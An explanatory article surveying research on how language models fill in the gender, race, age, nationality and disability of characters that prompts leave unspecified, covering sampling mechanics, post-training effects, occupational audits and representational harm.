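# What AI Models Should Assume About the Gender, Race, Nationality and Ability of Unspecified Characters

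## What does it mean for a character's identity to be left unspecified?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate many fictional people. Users ask them for bedtime stories, word problems, sample customers and practice patients. Most of these requests give a role or situation but little else about the person, so the model either supplies the character's gender, race, nationality and physical abilities or leaves them unstated.

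Suppose a user types "write a short story about an engineer", specifying only the character's job. The story has to call the engineer something, and most first names signal a gender, while many surnames suggest a family origin. A third-person story in English also soon needs a pronoun. A careful writer can avoid both a name and a pronoun, for instance by using a first-person narrator or repeating "the engineer", but this takes some effort. Race, religion and disability are easier to leave out because English grammar doesn't require them, though details such as a hometown or a grandmother's cooking can still imply them.

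In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six current models for a story of at most 120 words about someone with a given job (engineer was one of six) in a given country. A second prompt asked for a short character sketch. For every model, the typical combination of job and country produced an explicit gender in 100% of outputs, while the typical figure for race, religion and sexual orientation was zero. The zeros leave out anything implied only by names or cultural cues. "Maya led the engineering review" counted as giving no gender, so an engineer called Priya Raman would have counted as having no ethnicity, even though many readers would have inferred one.

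Gendered names and gendered pronouns also tend to appear together. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) examined ChatGPT characters and found that those with gendered pronouns had names like Mark or Sarah, while those without had names like Alex. Responses with no specified gender were also noticeably more generic.

### Stated, implied or open

An *unspecified prompt* is a request that calls for a person but does not state a given attribute of that person. The term applies to one attribute at a time. For example, "a story about a blind engineer" specifies disability but not gender or race.

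Many requests fall between stating a character's identity and leaving it open, because the setting implies part of it. A user who asks for an engineer aboard a German submarine in 1943 has in effect asked for a German man. An engineer in Lagos is probably Nigerian but could be of any gender or religion. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a doctor serving an impoverished district, a phrase that links the doctor's identity to a social position without determining it. They also set aside requests for historical reconstruction or a simulated workforce, since these call for a particular population and an ordinary story does not. There is no sharp line between a strong hint and a weak one, and a fair amount of the disagreement about what models should do comes from borderline cases.

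Whether an attribute can be left unspecified also depends on the kind of text. A story can run for pages without mentioning anyone's race. In a worked example, such as a percentage problem about someone buying shoes, the person is incidental and is often just a first name. A *persona* is an invented profile of a person for use in design, research or training data, and it is usually a description with blanks to fill. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) requested profiles of American workers using a template with seven fields, including gender and ethnicity, so each profile had to specify attributes that a story could leave out.

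Image generators are in much the same position as the persona template, because a picture of an engineer normally shows a particular person. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a test of two commercial image generators, found that neutral prompts did not produce neutral people and mainly exposed each system's own strong demographic tendencies. Text can leave a character's identity unspecified, and models sometimes do this. In *Neutrality Bites* (2026), six language models completed about 23,800 stories about animals, and on average 57.2% of the main characters had no gender, 40.6% were masculine and 2.2% were feminine. Animals are an easy case, because a story can call a bear "Bear" or "it" throughout, which wouldn't work for an engineer.

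### How the words get picked

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how a language model generates text. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word or only part of one. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" might get a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. At the lowest setting, the software always takes the most probable one.

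A model generates each word based on the words before it, so a character's identity can be settled very early. After the name "Maria", the pronoun "she" is almost certain. Much of what determines a character's gender may therefore be the random sampling of a name.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in billions of words of text, mostly from the web. If "the professor said that" is mostly followed by "he" in that text, the model learns the association. The result is a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but is bad at doing what people ask. The later stages are called *post-training*. Developers first train the model on example requests paired with good responses (instruction tuning). They then train it on pairs of responses in which a human or another model has marked the better one (preference alignment).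 Finally, they reward it for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

### The 80% example

A *base rate* is a group's share of a stated real population. Suppose 80% of the engineers in a certain country are men, and a model has learned this exactly, so it gives a male engineer a probability of 0.8 and a female engineer 0.2. Suppose a user then asks the model for a thousand stories.

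Suppose software starts from the correct figure that 80% of engineers are men and writes a thousand stories, each about one engineer. If it takes the likeliest gender every time, all thousand engineers are men. This is *modal choice*, after the statistical mode, the most common value in a set. If it samples in proportion, it writes about 800 men and 200 women. Both methods use the same figure, but modal choice removes women engineers from the stories. Sampling at half the normal temperature gives a result between the two, because it squares the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, making 94% of the characters men.

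The 80% figure is roughly true of software developers. Van der Linden and colleagues cite 2023 US labour statistics in which women were 20% of software developers and 15% of engineers.

The software usually indicates a character's gender through other words, such as a name, and rarely picks the word "male" itself. Suppose the model gives an engineer a 0.8 probability of being a man, split evenly over ten male names at 0.08 each, and a 0.2 probability of being a woman, all on the name "Maya". Maya is then the most likely single name. Software that always picked the most likely word would make the engineer a woman every time, even though the model's probabilities favour men four to one. So a lopsided result does not by itself show what the model learned about engineers.

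Models usually choose their outputs by random sampling, but the outputs still cluster because the underlying probabilities are uneven. When instruction-tuned models were asked for a number between 1 and 10 in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), 7 was the most common answer in 28 of 33 test conditions. In all 15 usable pairs of a base model and its tuned version, the distribution of answers was less even after tuning. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small instruction-tuned model that a coin had a 0.005 chance of heads and asked for a toss. The model put a probability of 0.678 on heads. The same model could usually identify a requested distribution when asked about it, so identifying a proportion and producing it are separate abilities.

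Post-training seems to make this worse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far the outputs of OLMo-2, an open model family, fell from the requested distribution throughout training, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The base model was already poor, averaging 0.236. The distance rose to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference alignment and 0.442 after the final stage. Using a larger model may not help, since *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that post-trained models' outputs can become more alike as the models get larger.

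The arithmetic behind this is short. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard result for training that rewards preferred responses while holding the model near its starting point. For two kinds of response it comes down to

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where the reward gap is how much better one kind scores than the other, and β is larger the more loosely training ties the model to where it began. Start with the engineers at 4 to 1. Suppose raters slightly favour the stories with men, perhaps for reasons unrelated to gender, and that β times the gap equals 2. The odds become about 30 to 1, or 97% men. Double β and the figure passes 99%. If the raters' slight preference runs the other way, the same two settings give 65% women and then 93% women.

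The identity a model most often gives a character need not match the base rate or the stereotype. Van der Linden and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 made 85% of its software developers and 78% of its engineers women, when the real shares are 20% and 15%. They link this to Google's reported tuning for diversity, which is plausible, though their data cannot show the cause.

Arabi and colleagues give a structural reason why ordinary post-training does not correct the problem. The usual reward scores each output separately, but a distribution is a property of many outputs. A thousand stories about male engineers may each be good, and nothing in the training penalises them for being alike.

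### One story and ten thousand

A *default* is what a model tends to supply, over many outputs, for an attribute the user left unstated. A single story gives almost no evidence of one. Suppose a user asks for a story about an engineer, and the model names him David. A model that always writes engineers as men would produce a man, but a model that samples in proportion to the share of men among engineers would also do so four times in five, so this one result barely helps to tell them apart. The name isn't a mistake either, because an invented character has no true identity for the model to get wrong, as Zheng and colleagues argue.

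Repeating the prompt makes proportional sampling easier to test. Under proportional sampling, ten men in a row would happen about one time in nine, but thirty in a row would happen only about once in 800 attempts, so thirty stories without a woman would be strong evidence against it. With a thousand stories, a model whose true rate is 80% will produce between roughly 77.5% and 82.5% men nineteen times out of twenty, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a model at 85%. Van der Linden and colleagues collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from three of their four models and 1,000 from the other. Counting cannot settle whether a pattern on this scale amounts to *representational harm*, meaning harm done by how a group is shown or left out.

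They also made every request in a separate conversation, so that the model could not balance one profile against the last. Ordinary use works in much the same way. Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever a model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends. A model that has just written an engineer named David for one user has no record of him when the next user asks for an engineer, so it cannot choose a woman to balance him. When users make identical requests, their engineers can differ only through chance within each conversation. Most users see only one engineer, so they have no way to notice the pattern.

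A model's default also depends on how it is prompted. In a side test with a single model, Zheng and colleagues used matching prompts in English and Chinese. Women made up 68.4% of the characters in English and 43.2% in Chinese. Any claim that a model "writes women" or "writes men" should therefore specify the prompt.

A default should give way once the user supplies more information. Dierking and colleagues give the example of a recipe assistant that suggests meat or dairy until it learns that the user is vegan. But when they trained models hard towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, the models got worse at taking the other side when explicitly instructed to. Their experiments did not involve fictional characters, but they are a reason to check that a model that writes men by default can still write a woman when a user asks for one.

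### The candidate policies

If a developer doesn't decide what a model should assume about unspecified characters, the model will still use whatever defaults it picked up in training. Developers have five main alternatives to relying on those defaults.

The model could mirror a real population, so that over many requests its engineers have the same demographic mix as the country's engineers, or perhaps its residents. (The mix that someone thinks the outputs ought to show is the *target distribution*.) It could go against the stereotype and make the engineer a woman because readers expect a man. It could leave the engineer's identity undescribed by avoiding pronouns and revealing names. It could draw each character's attributes at random from a distribution the developer has chosen. Or it could ask the user who the engineer should be, though Jurafsky and Martin report that current models tend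 to guess rather than ask clarifying questions.

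## What do current models choose, and what in their training produces it?

Each of those policies would replace a default that models already have, and the best-measured defaults concern the gender and race of people at work. In the largest study, van der Linden and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million profiles covering 41 US occupations from four models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 from China and Mistral-medium from France. They compared the profiles with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which limited them to two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic). Providers have since retired some of these models, so the audit shows the situation in roughly 2025. Some of the smaller studies below use newer models.

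### One gender per job

The audit's simplest measure is the top share, the percentage of profiles in the most common category. The median top share for gender was 100% for both DeepSeek and Mistral, meaning that each model gave every profile the same gender in at least half of the occupations. Gemini varied more, but it still gave over 90% of workers the same gender in 20 of the 41 occupations.

Van der Linden and colleagues also calculated Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a set of outcomes is:

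H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each category. With two genders, H is 0 if everyone is the same gender and 1 if the split is even. A workforce that is 80% male scores 0.72. The real occupations averaged 0.66, compared with 0.45 for Gemini and 0.30 for GPT-4. Mistral averaged 0.15, about the score of a 98-to-2 split. So for gender these models mostly make a modal choice.

| Model | Median top share, gender | Median top share, race | Women compared with the real share, at the median occupation |
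|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% | +10.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% | +9.1 points |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% | +6.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% | −7.6 points |

The gender a model repeats for an occupation is usually the real majority in that occupation. In 137 of the audit's 164 pairs of an occupation and a model, the model's majority matches the labour statistics. In the other 27 (16%) the model reverses it, and in 20 of those it portrays mostly women in a job held mostly by men.

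Chefs are the clearest reversal. Women are 23% of real chefs, but all four models made most chefs women, with shares from 59% to 100%. Three of the four did the same for chemists (36% women in reality) and doctors (46%). The result for doctors is not very surprising, since a model that gives every doctor the same gender will be wrong about half the time whichever it picks. Gemini also made most software developers women, which is harder to explain, and it produced ten of the 27 reversals.

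Reversals like this go back at least to 2024 and aren't confined to Google's models. In *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024) prompted four 2024 models for "an inspiring story" about someone in each of 20 professions, 100 times per profession and model. Men are 80% of real software engineers, but they were 1% of those in Gemini 1.5 Pro's stories and none of those in Claude 3 Opus's. The results for CEOs were similar. All of Claude's butchers and farmers were men, compared with a little over 70% in reality.

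The word "inspiring" may have encouraged unusual heroes, and the models that classified the stories had to answer male or female even when a story left gender open. But the word can't be the whole explanation, because when Mirza and colleagues requested stories about people who had committed crimes, Gemini 1.5 Pro made 96% of the offenders women for crimes such as fraud and drunk driving, though men commit most of both.

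The van der Linden audit has two summary figures for whether models write too many women overall, and they have opposite signs. Averaged over the 41 occupations, with each counting equally, women are modestly above their real share. The paper's conclusion that models over-represent women is based on this average, and "over-represent" has the same meaning here. The paper's pooled regression, however, puts women 6.1 percentage points below their real share.

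The regression fits a single curve that predicts the generated share of women from the real share. Its result is the curve's value at the median occupation, where women are about 36% of workers. The curve is S-shaped, running below the real figures in male-dominated jobs and above them in female-dominated ones, and at 36% it is below the real share. The large surpluses of women among chefs or engineers raise the average but have little effect on the curve's value at that one point, particularly as the fitting method gives less weight to occupations with extreme shares.

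Even so, the pooled estimate of −6.1 deserves little weight. In separate fits, three of the four models are above the real share at the median occupation, and the four estimates average about +5. Only Gemini, which has the most reversals towards women, has a negative estimate. The paper doesn't explain why pooling flips the sign. The S-shape is more robust, since it appears in all four models.

### Race, with and without a box to fill

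The shifts for race are bigger. Averaged over occupations and models, White workers were 31 percentage points below their real share and Black workers 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above. Because Black workers' real share is much smaller than White workers', a nine-point drop removes them almost entirely from most occupations, with a few exceptions such as GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers.

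Much of this comes from models associating jobs with a race, as they do with a gender. All four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by about 48 percentage points, making housekeepers almost exclusively Hispanic. The Asian share was 87 points too high among Mistral's biologists and 82 points too high among DeepSeek's librarians. Gemini is a partial exception. On average, it spread race within occupations about as widely as the real workforce does, with an entropy of 1.26 compared with 1.32 (the maximum for four groups is 2). But it was still close to uniform in the jobs with the strongest stereotypes, where 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks were Hispanic.

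Some of the White shortfall probably comes from how workers are labelled. The official statistics count a worker who is both Hispanic and White in both groups, so the real shares can add up to more than 100%. Fewer than 1% of the generated profiles had two labels. A housekeeper whom a model labels only "Hispanic" therefore isn't counted as White, though the Bureau might well have counted her as both. This is also why the four shifts sum to −11 points instead of zero. It doesn't affect the housekeeper result, which compares Hispanic shares directly.

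Fiction writers describe something different. *Fabula* (2026), an account of a storytelling tool and the writers who tried it, quotes one who deliberately gave no hints about the characters and found that "people were white and middle class". Another tried not to describe a character at all and kept getting a white man in his forties. These are impressions from a handful of users, and nobody counted how often it happened, but several users independently made the same complaint.

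Both findings can be right, because the audit's template requires a model to name an ethnicity, while a story can leave it unstated. Many readers will still assume that a character named Sarah in an unnamed suburb is white. Persona profiles are therefore poor evidence about race in fiction.

Stories do show strong links between attributes once the prompt states one of them. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, generated about 650,000 short stories with 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character and a situation such as going to a job interview. Three other models then read the story and recorded the character's profile on 19 dimensions, from gender and religion to income. For each pair of attributes the researchers calculated the lift:

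Lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

A lift of 2 for Jewish characters and finance jobs means that Jewish characters work in finance twice as often as characters in general. The study kept only pairs with a lift of at least 2 that passed a significance test. The pairing of Jewish characters with finance met both criteria in 12 of the 23 models, and the pairing of non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries met them in all 23.

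A panel of 247 people in the UK then rated the associations and judged between 20 and 45 from each model to be harmful stereotypes. Larger or more capable models did no better. The lift is the same for a rise from 1% to 2% as for a rise from 40% to 80%, so it shows the direction in which one attribute shifts another but not what the model chooses by default.

### Characters are about thirty

Age has had less attention than gender or race, but a good recent study includes prompts that leave it unspecified. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B to generate 594 stories on 22 everyday topics, such as debt repayment, online banking and making friends. A third of the prompts asked for a story "for a younger adult", a third "for an older adult" and a third "for a person".

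In the 198 stories "for a person", the median age of the protagonist was 30, and half the protagonists were between 27 and 34. Only 6% were aged 40 to 59. The fifteen who were 60 or over all came from Gemini. The median was 26 for stories about employment, career growth or future savings and 38 for stories about new technology. People in their forties and fifties often save money and repay debts too, so stories about these topics don't require a character in their twenties.

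Most of the stories never give an age, so Claude Opus 5.5 estimated it from clues such as career stage and family. Its own assumptions about age could have affected the estimates, but the median was also 30 in the 24% of stories that do state an age, which gives some support to the estimates. Sojib and colleagues also converted every story into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the open stories were to the other two sets. The open stories were closer to the younger-adult stories on 21 of the 22 topics, all except current politics.

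The phrase "for a person" is a weakness, because "for an older adult" might describe the audience instead of the character. This matters less for the open prompts, where neither reading suggests an age. Three models and one English template are still a small sample. The lack of middle-aged characters looks like the firmest result, partly because they were scarce under the other prompts too, where almost all the "younger" protagonists were under 30 and most of the "older" ones were at least 70.

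### Nationality and setting

There is little evidence about which nationality models choose when the prompt leaves it open, because most of the big story collections specify one. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a dataset of children's stories in eight languages, crosses 27 nationalities with six religions, two social classes and several family roles. Its prompts include a neutral option for the child's gender (just "child") but none for nationality. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, generated 11,850 stories with GPT-4o-mini, but only 50 left the nationality open. Their main finding is that stories for country after country share a plot, in which the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and fixes a minor problem by reviving tradition and organising a community event. The local details differ, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for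 Palestine.

*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a count of foreign characters. The researchers searched an existing set of 500,000 stories by older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) for characters with a nationality other than American. Half the prompts described a neutral situation, such as a doctor working an overtime shift, and half described an unequal pair, such as a doctor and a patient in need.

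The collection's neutral stories, about 250,000 in all, contained 210 characters with a stated foreign nationality or heritage, a rate of less than 0.1%. The paper reports 1.8% because it divides by only the 11,830 neutral stories that mention another country in any way, including Mexican food and trips to Paris. It then compares that 1.8% with the 14.3% of US residents who were born abroad.

Neither percentage measures what models choose when a prompt leaves nationality open, because every prompt said "American", which is close to asking for a character who isn't foreign. The search also covered only country names and words like "Mexican", so it would miss a character who came "from Cairo".

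The unequal pairs are more informative, because the prompt called the first character American and didn't specify the second's nationality. Foreign characters were in the weaker position 8,919 times and the stronger one 145 times, a ratio of about 61 to 1. Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine were mostly new employees mentored by an American software developer. Those from Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and five other countries were mostly patients. Italians made up 42% of the foreign characters in the stronger position, and nearly all of them were teaching somebody to cook.

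The prompt's wording encouraged this pattern by giving the American the stronger role. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second test with GPT-4.1 Nano, putting each of 195 countries in the stronger role in turn. Characters of another nationality became rare, appearing in only 172 of 292,500 stories, always in the weaker role. Prompts that named the United States produced more of them than prompts that named any other country. So when these models introduce a foreigner unprompted, they almost always cast that character as someone who needs help.

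Evidence on prompts that leave nationality fully open is scattered. Sojib and colleagues mention as a limitation of their study that the names and settings in their stories were predominantly Anglo-American, though none of the prompts named a country. Le Jeune and colleagues found that the setting follows the language of the prompt. Stories in Spanish and Portuguese were set mainly in Latin America, and native-born characters in Hindi stories were disproportionately South Asian.

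*Insidious by Design* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, given only the name "Sioux McKenna", wrote about a woman in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When the real Sioux McKenna logged in and tried again, the character became a higher education researcher in Makhanda, South Africa, drinking rooibos tea. Two sessions with one name can't show how often ChatGPT makes either choice.

Based on this fragmentary evidence, models probably default to an American or vaguely Anglo-American setting for English prompts. Nobody seems to have done a systematic count across many models, though it would be easy.

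### Disability

The evidence on disability is even thinner. Studies tend to specify a character's disability and then examine the portrayal, so they don't measure how often models make a character disabled when the prompt leaves this open. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), for example, compared social media posts that models wrote as a disabled person with posts they wrote as a "general person". The posts written as a disabled person tended to move from challenge through growth to acceptance, while the others mostly recounted an ordinary day.

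Le Jeune and colleagues used prompts that could leave a character's disability status unspecified. In all ten languages, poor characters were at least twice as likely to be disabled as characters in general. The study's headline results don't include how often characters were disabled overall, so disability could still be rare even among poor characters.

A reasonable guess is that the rate of disabled characters is low, since stories can easily leave disability out, but anyone who quotes a percentage should be able to cite a count.

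### Following one default through training

To find out where a default comes from, researchers need the intermediate versions of a model, and most companies release only the finished one. But for OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and a saved copy of the model after each stage. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter version to track the gender of invented workers through training.

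The study compared the base model with the copies saved after each of three post-training stages: instruction tuning, preference alignment and rewards for checkable answers. Each of the four versions wrote 20 stories for every combination of 15 jobs, two education levels (with and without a university education) and four temperature settings, for a total of 9,600 stories. The prompt didn't state a gender and told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. Another language model then labelled each character male, female or neither. On a separate set of stories whose prompts stated the gender, 90.5% of its labels were correct.

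Gadhia and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a female character are twice those in the base model, after controlling for job, education level and temperature. The last column below applies each ratio to a hypothetical job for which the base model makes half the characters female.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds ratio for a woman, against the base model | 95% interval | A 50% job becomes |
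|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% women |
| After preference alignment | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% women |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% women |

All three tuned versions wrote clearly more women than the base model did. Most of the change had happened by the end of instruction tuning. The paper also says that the odds rise with every stage, but the intervals overlap so heavily that the later increases in the point estimates could be noise.

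That first jump may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it a different prompt, a first-person introduction that breaks off at the opening of a story. The comparison between the base model and the tuned ones therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of wording. Wording seems unlikely to explain all of a more than twofold change in the odds, but this design can't rule that out. The three tuned versions shared a prompt, and the differences among them are small.

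Post-training also didn't start the lean towards women. In a preliminary check on 84 occupations, the base model already gave nearly all of them a higher share of women than the labour statistics do. This is awkward for the familiar account in which raw web text teaches a male default and later tuning overcorrects it. In OLMo 3, at least under these prompts, tuning pushed further in a direction the model was already going. (A prompt that lists gender and ethnicity among the details to fill in may itself encourage less obvious choices, so the base model might behave differently with a plainer one.)

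The ranking of jobs persisted through all this. The odds that a character was a woman were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. If the base model made 70% of its artists women, these ratios would make about 1.4% of its carpenters women, and multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise that to only about 4%. A university education doubled the odds that a character was a woman. The result resembles that of the occupational audit, with extra women in professional jobs and almost none in manual ones.

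The tuned versions wrote about women more often, but their stories about women weren't always more varied. In a parallel set of prompts that stated the gender, each tuned version's stories about men varied more in content than the base model's, by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after instruction tuning and indistinguishable from zero after the two later stages. This gap between men and women largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

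### The tuning data doesn't explain it

The jump in female characters at instruction tuning is too large to come from the model simply copying the ratio of female to male words in its training examples. OLMo 3's instruction-tuning set has about 2.1 million request-response pairs. Gadhia and colleagues counted the gendered words in it, such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs" against "he", "father" and "Mr", and found about 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, a female surplus of 7.7%. Copying that ratio would have raised the odds of a woman by a factor of about 1.08, but the measured factor was 2.31.

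Mentions of jobs in the same data lean the other way, with more references to men than women for most of the 15 occupations. However, the classifier behind this result processed only the users' requests, while instruction tuning trains a model to imitate the responses. The count would miss women programmers in the responses, even if there were many.

The study rules out one simple explanation, that the model wrote more women because it saw more female words, but several others remain possible. Gadhia and colleagues didn't count genders in the pairs of better and worse answers used for preference alignment, or test whether the people or models who marked the better answer favoured stories about women. Preference alignment can turn such a slight preference into a strong skew, but the largest jump came one stage earlier.

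The raw training text is a more likely source of models' choices of nationality and setting. Rettberg and Wigers review what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3, its last model with an itemised list of training data. The largest part was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that leans towards English and especially American content. Another part was pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The filters that developers apply to Common Crawl to remove pornography and hate speech also remove legitimate pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

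*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that quality filters tend to discard what members of a group write about themselves and keep what outsiders write about them. That would fit the patients and trainees in Nguyen and colleagues' stories, but the explanation is inferred from the make-up of the data. None of these sources traces a nationality default from one training stage to the next, the way Gadhia and colleagues traced gender.

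Models also depart from the world described in their training data. In the occupations where van der Linden and colleagues could compare pay, real men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women. Three of the four models gave men and women the same median salary, and Gemini's gap was $750. These models gave nearly every nurse one gender and nearly every truck driver the other, but gender made little or no difference to the salaries they assigned.

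### Guesses about developers' intentions

Van der Linden and colleagues cite a February 2024 company blog post for Google's diversity tuning. The post is about Gemini's image generator, so it doesn't establish how Google tuned its text models or whether a surplus of women engineers in their output reflects company policy.

The comparison with other models weakens the inference further. GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, which come from companies in three countries, all overrepresent women in the median occupation relative to their real share. OLMo 3 also overrepresents women, and its public training data doesn't contain a large enough surplus of women to explain this. Le Jeune and colleagues examined stories written by 23 models from ten providers, and a quarter of the harmful associations they found appeared in at least half of the models. Patterns found across so many companies' models are more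 likely to come from shared data and similar training methods than from each company making the same decision separately.

None of this shows that the lean is accidental, because Gadhia and colleagues measured what the model wrote after each stage and have no evidence about what anyone at the Allen Institute wanted it to write. A developer could settle the question for its own model by publishing the instructions it gives to raters and counts like these from before and after each stage.

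## What harm can a default do when no invented character is wrong?

If a model writes a thousand stories about nurses and makes every nurse a woman, no single story contains a mistake, because an invented nurse has no true gender. But many people who saw the whole set would say something had gone wrong. An account of the harm has to explain how the set can have a fault that no single story has.

Outside fiction, a series of choices is often wrong even when no single choice is. A teacher who calls only on boys for a whole term is at fault, even though there is nothing wrong with picking a boy to answer any one question. But real girls lose their turns in that classroom, whereas nobody loses a job when a model invents a male engineer. Zheng and colleagues argue that the model distributes "representational possibility", the chance that a person of some identity appears in the role at all. If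 thousands of stories contain no women engineers, women have received none of it. That identifies what a group might be missing, but it doesn't show that missing it does any harm.

### Who gets seen

The argument that defaults do harm comes mainly from media studies. It concerns representational harm, which lies in how people are represented, as opposed to allocative harm, which is the loss of something like a job or a loan. *Generative AI and the politics of visibility* (Gillespie, 2024) lists five representational harms, taken from earlier work by Katzman and colleagues: denying people the chance to identify themselves, treating a social group as more fixed than it is, stereotyping the group, demeaning it and erasing it. The first hardly matters for invented characters, but the other four can all happen in fiction.

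Erasure has an older name, *symbolic annihilation*, which Gerbner and Gross used in 1976 and Tuchman in 1978. Gillespie applies it to early television, where minority groups were almost entirely absent and the few minority characters were often caricatures, villains or irrelevant to the plot. The idea behind the term is that people learn partly from stories who belongs in ordinary life, including whether they themselves do.

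Gillespie tested whether chatbots leave the same gaps by running each of five prompts about 50 times on each of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing in spring 2023. One prompt asked for a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after. Of the 198 stories, one was clearly about a same-sex couple. Another prompt asked for a story about a couple whose parents object to their marriage. One story in 200 had a same-sex couple, and it was the only one in which the parents objected to the couple's sexuality.

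One in 198 is a low count, but it gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. A tool that wrote same-sex couples 2% of the time would produce one or none in 198 stories about one time in 11. At a rate of 5%, that would happen about one time in 2,000. Gillespie doesn't present the counts as statistical measures, and they are best read as a sign that the rate was low.

A group can also appear often but in a narrow role, and counting its members would not reveal the problem. When the prompt described someone who faces discrimination at work and goes home to cook a favourite meal, 195 of the 200 protagonists were women.

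Gillespie argues that visibility matters to two audiences. Members of a minority want to see people like themselves. Other people, including some who are indifferent or hostile to the group, learn from seeing it in ordinary stories that it has a place in society.

Harm by erasure seems to depend on how visible a group is overall, so nobody can establish it from a model's outputs without considering what else people read and watch. In the profession stories described earlier, Claude 3 Opus never makes a software engineer a man. If women lose something when every fictional engineer is a man, men should lose something here too, except that they can find plenty of male engineers in films and books.

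### Star students and struggling students

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) made a much larger count in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, covering the roles that characters play as well as their absence. They later revised the study as *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*. Nguyen and colleagues used 500,000 stories from this study in their search for foreign characters.

The 100 prompts covered 50 scenarios about school, work and relationships, each in a neutral and an unequal version. In one scenario, the neutral prompt asked for an American student who excels in science class, and the unequal prompt asked for an American star student who mentors a struggling student. Five models from 2023 answered each prompt 1,000 times.

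No prompt mentioned race or gender. The researchers took gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names, because about 91% of the stories used first names only. For most groups they relied on Florida voter records, in which 27 million people had stated their own race:

racial likelihood of a name = people with that name who identify with the race / all people with that name

In the Florida records, 88.0% of people named John are White, so each character named John adds 0.88 to the count of White characters and a total of 0.12 to the counts of other groups. The records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern or Pacific Islander people, so the researchers estimated the figures for those groups from the names of people on Wikipedia.

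This method suits averages better than individual characters. If a model named every character John, it would score 88% White, though many American readers might picture a White man every time. A Native American character called James would count as 87% White. No name the models generated had more than a 10% likelihood of belonging to a Native American person, so a count of names would miss most Native American characters even if the models wrote many. Florida also has an unusually old population and a history of migration from Cuba. A reader in Manila or Warsaw would have other associations with the name Maria.

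In the neutral stories, between 71% and 84% of characters were White by this measure, depending on the model and the type of scenario, compared with 59% in the 2021 census. Shieh and colleagues divide a group's share of characters by its share of the US population to get a representation ratio, where 1 means parity. The median ratio across models for White characters was 1.25 in school stories and 1.34 in work stories. It was below 1 for every other racial group, and as low as 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters in work stories. Non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10, and couples of two women had a ratio of 0.28.

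The occupational audit found the opposite, with White workers underrepresented relative to their real share, but it used newer models and a template with a field for ethnicity. Anyone who claims that models erase a racial group should therefore specify the kind of text and the generation of models.

The contrast between the neutral and unequal stories doesn't depend on a census, because it compares the models with themselves. These are the counts for some common names in the school stories, summed over the five models:

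| Name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

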